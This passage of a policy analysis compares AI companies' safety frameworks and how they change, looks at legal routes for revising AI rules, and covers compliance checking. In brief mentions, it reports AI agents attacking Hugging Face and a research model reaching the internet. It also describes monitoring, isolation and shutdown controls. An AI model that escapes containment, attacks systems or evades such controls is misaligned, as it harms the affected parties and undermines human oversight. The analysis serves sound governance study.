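Version 2.0 extended the three-month limit to six months and dropped the sixfold margin. Anthropic said the shorter cycle had pushed its teams to favor frequent tests over good ones, and that nobody could yet predict the right margin with confidence. Both reasons are believable, but in each case Anthropic relaxed a rule it had failed to meet, and outsiders no longer had a number for checking whether a model was too close to a dangerous level of capability. SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies'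 risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5.

In version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to keep out. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger was many people using an unguarded model, that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to this, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument is sensible, but it applied equally well seven months earlier, when Anthropic wrote version 2.0. The timing suggests that the company may have struggled to meet the standard as written.

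The next table sorts the main changes by direction.

| Version | Tightened | Loosened or clarified |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Longer interval between tests, and no fixed margin |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping states develop weapons | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | | Security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
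| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | No more promise to keep risk acceptable whatever rivals do |
| 3.1, April 2026 | | Clearer definition of doubled progress, and of Anthropic's freedom to pause |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust that oversees Anthropic can request outside reviews | |
| 3.3, May 2026 | | Reworded threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
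| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a report | Fewer employees see the full reports, and the AI research threshold is narrower |

The narrower threshold in version 3.4 excludes a case that had come up in discussion. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI, but AI kept it steady. AI would then have doubled the pace, but Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed, because it wants to detect runaway acceleration. Four months later the company declared that it had met even the narrower threshold, so the rewording didn't let it avoid the threshold for long.

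### The 2026 rewrite

According to Anthropic, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy was a complete rewrite, and version 3.4, which keeps the same structure, was still current on 2 December 2026. The rewrite mainly changed what the company promises to do on its own. In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

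| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When must training or release stop? | Whenever safeguards can't keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable | When Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its close rivals have strong safeguards, and its own case for safety falls short. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" pausing |
| What security is due? | A set standard at each threshold, rising with the danger | At least ASL-3 protections, plus research on stronger security. Protection against most state attacks is a recommendation to the whole industry |
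| What if competitors do less? | Anthropic might lower its safeguards, but would acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation | Anthropic can go ahead, but must publish its reasoning. Its board and the trust must approve if the comparison with rivals is a major reason |

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one careful company pauses and the others don't, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models.

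A pause makes things worse only if it raises the risk from rivals by more than it lowers the developer's own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the imaginary developer Larkfield and its two rivals each add one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. If Larkfield pauses, the total falls from three points to two. But if its customers move to a careless rival, which grows and now adds 2.5 points, the total rises to 3.5. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much a pause would raise the risk from rivals, and it acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

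The conditions for a compulsory delay are also hard to meet. One requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, and the other strong evidence that every close competitor has good safeguards. Neither covers the situation in which a race is most dangerous, where several companies have similar models and safeguards of uneven quality, as they did in 2026.

When version 3.0 came out, Chris Painter of the evaluator METR told *Time* that moving away from fixed thresholds could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. The timing also raised questions because, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached the old policy's lower threshold for automating AI research. But the old policy was not about to force a halt. Crossing that threshold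 would have required a written case about the risk of misaligned models, and Anthropic was already writing something similar for its newest models.

The new policy requires more disclosure in return. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. Version 3.4 also calls for a strong argument that the risk is low, rather than listing required safeguards for future models, an approach Anthropic now considers "overly rigid". The company concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

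Anthropic also sets itself non-binding public goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one that the company met in October 2026, about three months early. The goal was to build an in-house method that finds at least as many ways around its biological-weapons filters as the outsiders it pays to find them. Anthropic compared an automated system with the rewards programmes it ran from April to September. The goal was specific and had a deadline, but Anthropic chose it and judged the result itself.

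A gap in the definitions could weaken one of the new safeguards. An outside review is compulsory when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research. But Zinner notes that the company based its November declaration on future models, not its newest one. On a literal reading, Anthropic has crossed its most important threshold but has no model that makes the review compulsory.

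Yet Anthropic has since gone further than its policy seems to require. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause seems to be voluntary, so the company could end it whenever it likes.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

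OpenAI's first framework, a beta version from December 2023, rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories. The company could release a model only if its risk with safeguards was rated medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below. OpenAI also planned to test models each time their effective compute doubled during training.

OpenAI replaced the first version in April 2025 with the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dropped the two lower ratings. A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI now tests models before release and at chosen points in training, with no fixed interval.

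Some of the changes made OpenAI's framework stricter. The company made self-improvement a separate category and began to assess each safeguard directly. Previously it had repeated the ability tests on a model with its safeguards on, an approach it now calls flawed. Other changes narrowed the framework. OpenAI moved political persuasion to its general usage policies, and nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for research. It also gave less priority to safety drills, in favour of continuous testing.

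The framework lists security practices for High models, such as encryption, strict limits on staff access and round-the-clock monitoring, but has no such list for Critical models. OpenAI must halt development of Critical models until it has specified what security and safeguards would be enough.

A new clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements for a danger if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

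That last condition can allow a company to weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose Larkfield adopts the same clause. Its filter misses 1% of requests for help with a cyberattack, and a rival's misses 20%. Larkfield could let its own rate rise to 19% and still be more protective than the rival, although 19 times as many dangerous requests would get through. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent this, and Larkfield itself would judge whether that condition was met. Criminals might go to the rival anyway, but if every company makes the same calculation, safeguards across the market fall toward the level of the weakest.

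### OpenAI's pauses and controls in 2026

OpenAI slowed its AI training in August 2026, when the framework's strictest clause became relevant. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, gives as reasons the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Axios described a narrower, two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

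In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring increased the computing it needed by about 20%. The day before, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

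On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and described the safeguards it considered necessary. The requirement to halt development lasts only until OpenAI has specified such safeguards, and OpenAI decides what they are. The requirement still had some effect, since the company slowed training and paid for expensive monitoring. But a more hurried company could have met the same requirement with a much weaker standard.

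A second pause followed within weeks. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because new abilities are harder to predict in AI than in aviation or nuclear power.

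OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out controls for three stages. Researchers keep new models in isolated environments with no live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test that isolation. When staff start using a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. After release, the controls aim to prevent misuse and misbehaviour on a large scale. A model must pass a review before it moves to the next stage.

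OpenAI's system automatically stops a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged about four messages every 35 seconds, so such an order would have stopped them almost at once. But OpenAI didn't know about the attack, so nobody would have given the order. Detection therefore matters more than halting speed, and it is much harder to measure.

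### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and revised it substantially in February and September 2025. Under the first version, if a model neared a dangerous level before safeguards were ready, the company would pause release or development or take other precautions, such as more precise tests. Under the February 2025 version, its response might include a pause.

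The second version also recommended a security level for each dangerous ability. But it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and whether Google DeepMind adopted them could depend on whether other developers took similar steps. The company therefore had a version of the competitor clause two months before OpenAI did, and a year before Anthropic made competition central to its policy.

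In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety framework to cover models that might manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale or resist human control. It also planned to review safety cases before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Like Anthropic's risk reports, these reviews would add scrutiny where the company has no fixed limit.

### What comparisons of the frameworks have found

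METR's 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, collects passages from twelve companies' policies and sorts them by subject. Recurring elements include conditions for halting development, the timing of tests, outside oversight and a procedure for updating the policy. Readers can use the comparison to check whether a company has addressed a subject, but it doesn't score how well the company has done so.

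*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also from 2025, does score companies' frameworks. It uses 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Nearly all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on risk, a clear level of ability at which development would pause, and a systematic search for unknown dangers.

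The researchers scored documents, so a company could raise its score by writing more without changing what its engineers do. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite, version 3, which would probably score higher on disclosure but lower on pausing. Its overall score would depend on how the researchers weighed the two.

Thresholds for automated research are as hard to compare as the cyber thresholds that Anterola and colleagues studied. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman AI researcher or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. If AI tripled a company's pace of progress, the company could have passed Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's speed criterion.

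The frameworks influence one another. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on abilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that it drew on a Meta framework for its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. In his November essay, Amodei argues that good practice spreads this way because companies compete for staff who care about safety. If so, bad practice could also spread when a respected company drops a promise and makes it easier for others to do the same.

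### What the law requires of a revision

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The EU's Code of Practice requires an assessment every 12 months, or sooner if the company has reason to think the framework no longer works, for example after a serious incident. The company must give each update a version number, explain what changed and why, and get the update to the AI Office within five business days.

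Neither law requires a company to get approval for changes to its safety framework. In the earlier virus trial, Larkfield's model raised novices' success rate by a factor of 1.7, and the company had promised stronger safeguards above 1.5. California can fine Larkfield for breaking its own framework if it releases the model without those safeguards, but if it first raises the threshold to 1.8, the release may not break any rule.

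Larkfield would have to publish the new figure and its reasons, but by then the model could have been on sale for four weeks. California could argue that a change doesn't count until the company has published it, though the law is unclear on this. The EU's AI Office would learn of the change sooner, and could object that the new framework falls short of the state of the art, which the Code requires it to meet. Anthropic's policy is stricter than California's law on this point, because it requires the company to publish each new version by the day it takes effect.

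An early accusation under SB 53 depended on the wording of OpenAI's safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that it had promised for models rated High for hacking. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were required only if the model could also act on its own for long periods. The framework supports both readings, because it lists the safeguards without that condition but mentions long-range autonomy when explaining the risk.

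It may also matter which document the law covers. OpenAI has designated a separate text, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. The highest level for hacking in this text is almost identical to the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, but it doesn't require OpenAI to halt development. It rules out release while OpenAI judges the remaining risk unacceptable. The company's strictest promise, to halt development, may therefore be outside the document that California can most easily enforce. Anthropic also uses a separate compliance framework to address SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

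SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, including those in the other documents. If OpenAI knew that its 35-second halt didn't work, California could act even if the claim appeared only on a website. But OpenAI could stop using the system and announce that it had done so without breaking this rule.

### Learning from experience, or escaping a commitment?

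In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his personal views, defends the company's 2026 rewrite of its policy. The policy was never as binding as many people thought, because Anthropic could always revise it and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. Karnofsky expects some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". This is understandable, because the opening promise in version 2.2 was much more prominent than this exception.

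*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concludes that being honest about constraints is better than making a promise Anthropic won't keep. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return. It values the new reports, though they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

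A company that openly says it won't stop alone gives legislators a strong reason to apply the same rule to all its competitors. Anthropic itself thinks outside bodies should decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. But until such a rule exists, the company's position leaves the public with less protection.

Revisions sometimes reflect real learning. Tests go out of date, and a company that had to keep using its 2023 tests would waste time it could use for better ones. But a company under pressure can give the same explanation. A change is more suspicious if it comes just before the old rule would have applied, if the argument for it was available much earlier, or if nothing that outsiders can check replaces the old rule. Anthropic's 2025 change on insiders meets all three conditions. The longer testing interval of 2024 looks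 less suspicious, because the new limit was still a number that outsiders could check.

The law could make this easier to judge by letting a company tighten its framework immediately but delaying any loosening until 60 days after publication. The looser rules would never apply to a model that the company had already started testing. Under such a law, Anthropic could still have dropped the protection against insiders, but not in time for Claude Opus 4. Larkfield couldn't have moved its line from 1.5 to 1.8 after seeing the result.

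The drawback is that a company would sometimes have to follow a bad rule for two more months, so a regulator would need the power to waive the wait. Companies might also promise less because promises would be harder to withdraw. California's law sets no minimum to prevent that. The EU requires frameworks to be state of the art, which could provide a minimum if the AI Office is willing to tell a company that its promises are too weak.

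## Who can change a legal requirement, and how long does it take?

A company can rewrite its own safety framework in weeks, but a legal requirement changes only when someone with authority over it follows the right procedure. In recent examples, this took from one day to more than four years.

### From one day to four years

Emergency orders are the fastest way to change a legal requirement. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the next day the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 aircraft of that type. The SAFE AI draft in Congress would give the Commerce Secretary a similar power to halt AI models.

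Guidance explains how officials interpret a law but doesn't change the law itself. The European Commission took less than three months to produce its guidelines for general-purpose models, from opening a consultation on 22 April 2025 to publishing them on 18 July. Guidance can still determine who has duties. The rule that exempts most companies that modify someone else's model is in those guidelines, not in the AI Act, so the Commission could tighten it in about three months, although a court doesn't have to accept the Commission's interpretation.

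The EU's Code of Practice took ten months, from the drafters' first meeting in September 2024 to the Commission's approval in August 2025. The AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and help with reviews of the Code, but sets no date for one. Amending a few clauses should take less time than writing the whole text. But the Code is voluntary, so a company that dislikes a stricter version can refuse to sign it.

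A delegated act lets the Commission amend specific parts of an EU law that the law itself allows it to change. The Commission consults national experts, usually takes public comments for four weeks and then adopts the text. Parliament or the member states' Council has three months to block it and can extend that by three more. On 29 October 2024, the Commission published a draft delegated act on researchers' access to data from online platforms, and the final version took effect exactly a year later.

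US agencies usually have to publish a draft rule, take comments and respond to them. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will also administer the state's RAISE Act, released a first draft of stricter cybersecurity rules on 29 July 2022 and the final version on 1 November 2023, 15 months later. The department testified to state legislators that it had adopted or amended 54 regulations since August 2021, more than one a month. Federal rules can take much longer. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined 16 federal rules and found that they took about four years on average.

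State legislatures can act surprisingly quickly. California's SB 53 took effect just under 12 months after it was introduced. New York's RAISE Act will have taken nearly 22 months when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, counting from 5 March 2025, the introduction date given in *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Part of that time went on amending the law after the governor had signed it. She and the legislature had agreed on the changes in December 2025. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), dates from 8 January 2026, and she signed the changes on 27 March, so even an amendment with no real opposition took 78 days.

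Technical standards are slower, because committees of experts from many companies and countries have to agree. The International Organization for Standardization says it usually takes about three years to develop one. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, and they missed the April 2025 deadline. The AI Act itself took longer. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply 51 months after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021.

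A legislature can be faster than an agency, as when California passed SB 53 in less time than New York needed for its cybersecurity rule. But these figures leave out failed bills. Counting from February 2024, when Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which was later vetoed, California needed almost 23 months to get a frontier AI law. An agency doesn't have to win a vote in two chambers, and it can work when the legislature isn't in session.

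### What a delay costs

If a rule takes L months to change and an ability doubles every T months, the ability grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(L/T)

The table applies the UK AI Security Institute's two estimates for hacking tasks, 4.7 months and the earlier eight months, to the durations above. It also includes the 18-month delay that Hashim and colleagues report between the SAFE AI draft becoming law and most of its measures taking effect.

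| Route | Time taken | Growth if ability doubles every 4.7 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order (FAA grounding) | 1 day | None | None |
| Guidance (EU guidelines) | 3 months | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Code of practice (EU) | 10 months | 4.4-fold | 2.4-fold |
| EU delegated act (platform data) | 12 months | 5.9-fold | 2.8-fold |
| State law (SB 53) | 12 months | 5.9-fold | 2.8-fold |
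| State agency rule (New York cybersecurity) | 15 months | 9-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Waiting period in the SAFE AI draft | 18 months | 14-fold | 4.8-fold |
| State law (RAISE) | 22 months | 26-fold | 6.7-fold |
| Technical standard | 36 months | 200-fold | 23-fold |

The last row mostly shows the risk of extrapolating an exponential curve, since nobody knows whether a trend measured since late 2024 will last another three years.

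Suppose the best model of Larkfield, the imaginary developer, can carry out attacks that would take an expert 10 hours, and officials want stronger safeguards in place before any model reaches 40 hours. At the faster rate, Larkfield would reach 40 hours in 9.4 months. New guidance would arrive in time. A delegated act that took a year would arrive when the best model could manage 59 hours, and a 15-month agency rule when it could manage 91. For the agency rule to be on time, officials would have to start work before anyone was worried, when the best model could manage only about 4.4 hours.

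Officials can avoid some of the problems caused by delay if they write a rule for the models they expect when it takes effect, rather than the ones they have tested. A limit on risk also goes out of date more slowly than a list of approved tests.

The Commerce Department could use the 18-month wait in the SAFE AI draft to hire evaluators and write standards, and keep revising the standards until they became binding. The danger is that officials would finish them early and then resist every late change. Representative Sara Jacobs has described the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes", according to her office. For the first 18 months, most of that adaptation would have to come through the emergency power.

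### Where each law puts the power

California's legislature kept the power to change SB 53. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Under the clause, as reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must consider whether a company can work out before training if the law covers it, whether the definitions are simple to apply, and whether outsiders can check the answer. The department must also follow any federal definition that fits SB 53's purposes.

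The law does not change until the legislature adopts a recommendation, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with the yearly report, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

The department stopped accepting public comments for its first report on 1 June 2026, five weeks before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. If the department reports on 1 January 2027 and the legislature passes a new definition that year, the definition would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, 19 months after comments closed. The legislature can make a law effective immediately only by a two-thirds vote in each house.

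The department's yearly report covers only who is subject to the law. The department doesn't have to assess whether companies should do more or report more kinds of incident. SB 53 includes a finding that smaller companies' models may become dangerous later and that "additional legislation may be needed" when they do (quoted in Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

New York gave a regulator more power, which Gluck identifies as one of the main differences between the two laws. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may adopt rules as needed to implement RAISE, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The law firm Davis Polk explains that the office can also approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and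 Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls this authority broad and suggests that the department may try to lead on AI as it has on cybersecurity.

Even broad authority to implement a law is narrower than authority to amend it. The New York office could probably specify how much detail a safety framework needs about testing, but it probably couldn't raise the threshold of 10^26 operations or shorten the 72-hour reporting deadline, because the statute sets both.

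In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold and the criteria for designating smaller models by delegated act. That power lasts for five years from August 2024. It renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time. Changing the four duties on testing, risk, incidents and security would take a new EU law. The Commission may rarely need one, because the duties are general enough that it can ask for more under the same wording as good practice improves, as long as the courts accept its interpretation.

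The federal government's classified hacking benchmark is the easiest American test to revise, but it is not binding on anyone. The director of the National Security Agency can presumably change the qualifying score without asking Congress.

### California tries a shorter route

On 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom tried to speed up the revision of California's AI safety laws. His *Executive Order N-9-26* gave the state's Government Operations Agency 59 days to recommend changes. Newsom wanted advice on whether to require developers to host independent assessors in their laboratories, have their safety documents independently verified, build a working "kill switch", and report more kinds of incident in which they lose control of a model.

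*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026) summarises the agency's answer, which went further. The agency proposed that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards, and that independent testers check models during training, development and use. The state could cap recursive self-improvement and, in an emergency, order an immediate shutdown. The standards would apply to all AI companies. If the legislature takes that literally, they would cover far more companies than SB 53 does.

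Newsom had convened an earlier group of experts after vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, and that group took about nine months to report. The 2026 review took two months, though it had the earlier report and a year of SB 53 to build on. Two months is a short time to judge whether a kill switch is technically feasible, but the review shows that a government can finish the study stage much faster when events give it a reason to.

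The later stages are harder to shorten. An executive order can make state agencies work faster, but it can't impose new duties on companies, so the proposals need a statute. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The first bills appeared on 7 December. SB 27 would need the two-thirds vote for its limits on AI research to start on 1 April 2027, as proposed.

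Even after a law is passed, putting it into practice takes time. Earlier in September Newsom had signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying independent verification organisations. In his order, he told the agency to hurry but gave it until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria that applicants must meet.

The proposals leave open who would revise the baseline standards. If the legislature writes them into a statute, each change could require a new vote and take another year. If it lets an agency set them, a change might take 15 months with full public comment, or much less if the agency could issue temporary rules. The choice between statute and agency will probably affect safety in 2029 more than whether the first version takes effect in April or January.

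### Planned adaptation

Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for rules designed from the start to be revised in light of experience. Under their definition, the government commits in advance to reconsidering a rule and takes steps to produce the knowledge it will need to do so. They found few examples in a survey of US environmental, health and safety regulation.

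An agency may avoid reviewing a rule because a review costs money and may show that the agency made a mistake. Companies that have already paid to comply and campaigners who fought for the rule may not want it to change. Research takes years and usually needs a separate budget, which a legislature can cut without changing the rule.

Air quality is one of the better examples. In 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set its first limits on fine particles, the soot and dust small enough to lodge deep in the lungs. The EPA relied heavily on two long studies of death rates in polluted cities, and industry disputed them. President Clinton promised another review before areas would have to act on the new limits, and Congress paid for a research programme. An independent institute reanalysed the original data from both studies and largely confirmed the results in 2000. When the EPA finished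 its review in 2006, it cut the daily limit from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre.

That review took nine years, although the Clean Air Act requires one every five years. The EPA left its 1978 limit on lead in place for 30 years and then cut it by 90%. It acted only after campaigners sued over the missed deadlines and a court ordered a review. A review deadline therefore works best if somebody outside the agency can enforce it.

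SB 53 has some elements of planned adaptation, but they are poorly connected. The technology department conducts the yearly review, while incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments go to the Office of Emergency Services. That office's first public report on incidents isn't due until 2027, so the department will probably make its first recommendations before then. Incidents also aren't on the list of things the department must consider. The legislature could improve this with little effort by having the two offices share their evidence, widening the review to cover safeguards and reporting, and requiring a vote on each recommendation within, say, 90 days.

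Planned adaptation for AI would also require funding for research that companies have little reason to do. If legislators adopt a threshold for help with biological weapons on thin evidence, they could fund trials with novices at the same time and schedule the review for when the results are due. That would make an uncertain threshold easier to defend, as the research programme did for the 1997 limits.

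### Aircraft and nuclear reactors

The FAA can revise safety requirements for aircraft already in service by issuing an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition in a particular type of aircraft. It issues hundreds a year. Most go through public comment first, but in urgent cases the FAA can issue a directive before taking comments. The system relies on mandatory defect reports from manufacturers and airlines, through which the FAA usually learns of a fault before it causes many accidents.

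An AI regulator could issue similar directives. If researchers found a jailbreak that got past Larkfield's filter and several rivals' filters, the regulator could give every affected company five days to block it, without rewriting the general rules on safeguards. For models that run on the developer's computers, the repair would reach every customer at once, whereas mechanics have to fix aircraft one at a time. The repair would do nothing for a model whose weights anyone can download.

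A regulator can also act quickly but choose the wrong measure. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that gave pilots instructions for handling the fault, but it left the flawed software in place and the aircraft in service. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. The FAA had the legal power to ground the fleet after the first crash but underestimated the problem, so a faster procedure wouldn't have helped.

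Nuclear regulation shows how the law can make safety requirements hard to tighten. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, US reactor owners complained of a stream of expensive new requirements for plants they had already built. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's backfit rule, as revised in 1988, generally allowed the Commission to order a change to an existing plant only if the change would substantially increase safety and the benefit justified the cost. Exceptions included changes needed to provide "adequate protection" of the public.

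The rule affected how the Commission responded to the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011. A year later, the Commission ordered US plants to prepare for losing power and cooling, treating this as a matter of adequate protection. Its staff also recommended filters on the emergency vents of some reactors to catch radioactive material in an accident. The staff thought other considerations justified the filters even though the calculated benefits didn't cover the cost, but the Commission never required them.

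An AI regulator would find the same test much harder to pass. Suppose a new safeguard would cost Larkfield $30 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a major cyberattack from 2% to 1%. If the attack would cause $1 billion in damage, the safeguard's yearly benefit is $10 million and the regulator couldn't require it. If the attack would cause $10 billion in damage, the benefit is $100 million and the regulator could require it. Since nobody can estimate either the chance or the damage that precisely, a company could contest every new requirement for years. AI developers also need the protection less. A reactor runs for decades, so a rule change can ruin an investment made long before, but an AI developer replaces its leading model within months and can build new requirements into the next one.

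### What could go wrong with delegation

Giving an agency the power to change requirements makes revision easier, but voters can't remove the agency's staff. How much risk the public should bear, and for what benefit, is a political choice. The legislature can keep that choice by setting the acceptable level of risk itself and leaving the tests and safeguards to the agency. In the EU, Parliament or the Council can also veto a delegated act. The US Congress can't simply copy this veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an executive decision without passing a bill and sending it to the president.

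Courts may also strike down a rule that exceeds an agency's authority. In 2014 New York's highest court threw out New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks because it thought the board of health had made a policy choice that belonged to the city council. Larkfield could make the same argument if New York's new AI office prohibited the release of models above some level of danger, especially since the legislature removed a similar prohibition from RAISE. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the general practice of federal courts deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Legislatures can best protect rules from these challenges by drafting statutes precisely, which leaves courts little to interpret. For example, a statute could allow the agency to set the compute threshold anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 operations.

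Regulatory capture is harder to prevent through the wording of the law. The companies will send experts to every consultation, and the agency will depend on them for much of its information. If the agency has to publish its evidence and explain each decision, including decisions not to act, outsiders can at least challenge its evidence and reasoning. Under air quality law, campaigners can also sue over a missed review.

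Supporters of strict rules should worry most that an agency can loosen requirements as easily as it can tighten them. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, required developers to report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Repealing a statute would have required an act of Congress. But it would also be a mistake to make every requirement hard to loosen, because a compute threshold that never rises will eventually cover hundreds of ordinary models.

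Expiry dates can help with emergency orders and exemptions from safety requirements, which should expire unless the agency justifies them again. The basic requirements should not have expiry dates, because they could lapse while they are still needed. In July 2023, the law under which the US government regulated security at high-risk chemical plants expired because Congress failed to renew it, and inspections stopped although nobody had shown that the plants had become safer.

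New York's general law on rulemaking lets an agency adopt an emergency rule at once, if public health or safety requires it, while it writes a permanent one. The emergency rule lasts up to 90 days, and the agency can renew it for 60 days at a time. If the financial department used this power to make Larkfield and its rivals fix their filters, and then needed 15 months to write a permanent rule, it would have to renew the emergency rule seven times. The renewals would take a lot of paperwork, but each one would force officials to state in public why the emergency hadn't ended.

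## Who checks compliance, and how independent are they?

A regulator could order Larkfield, the imaginary developer, to fix its filter within five days, but someone would then have to check whether the repair worked. Larkfield's engineers know the filter best, but they also have the most to lose if it is still faulty. By December 2026, federal officials could test an American developer's models, or the developer could hire its own auditor. It would soon also be able to choose a private body certified by California. A useful checker needs enough access to find a fault, the skill to recognise it and no reason to fear reporting it. Even then, the checker's report achieves little unless someone has to act on it.

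### Federal testers

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, called for a voluntary framework for sharing new models with the government, as well as the classified hacking benchmark. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the developer of a "covered frontier model" can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government also helps choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

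The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, which may happen well before the public launch. If Larkfield wanted to give its model to banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, it would hand the model to the government on 1 September. Officials would have about 21 working days, just over the 20 that are appropriate for most risks under the EU's Code of Practice. But 30 days is a maximum, so Larkfield could give officials only three days.

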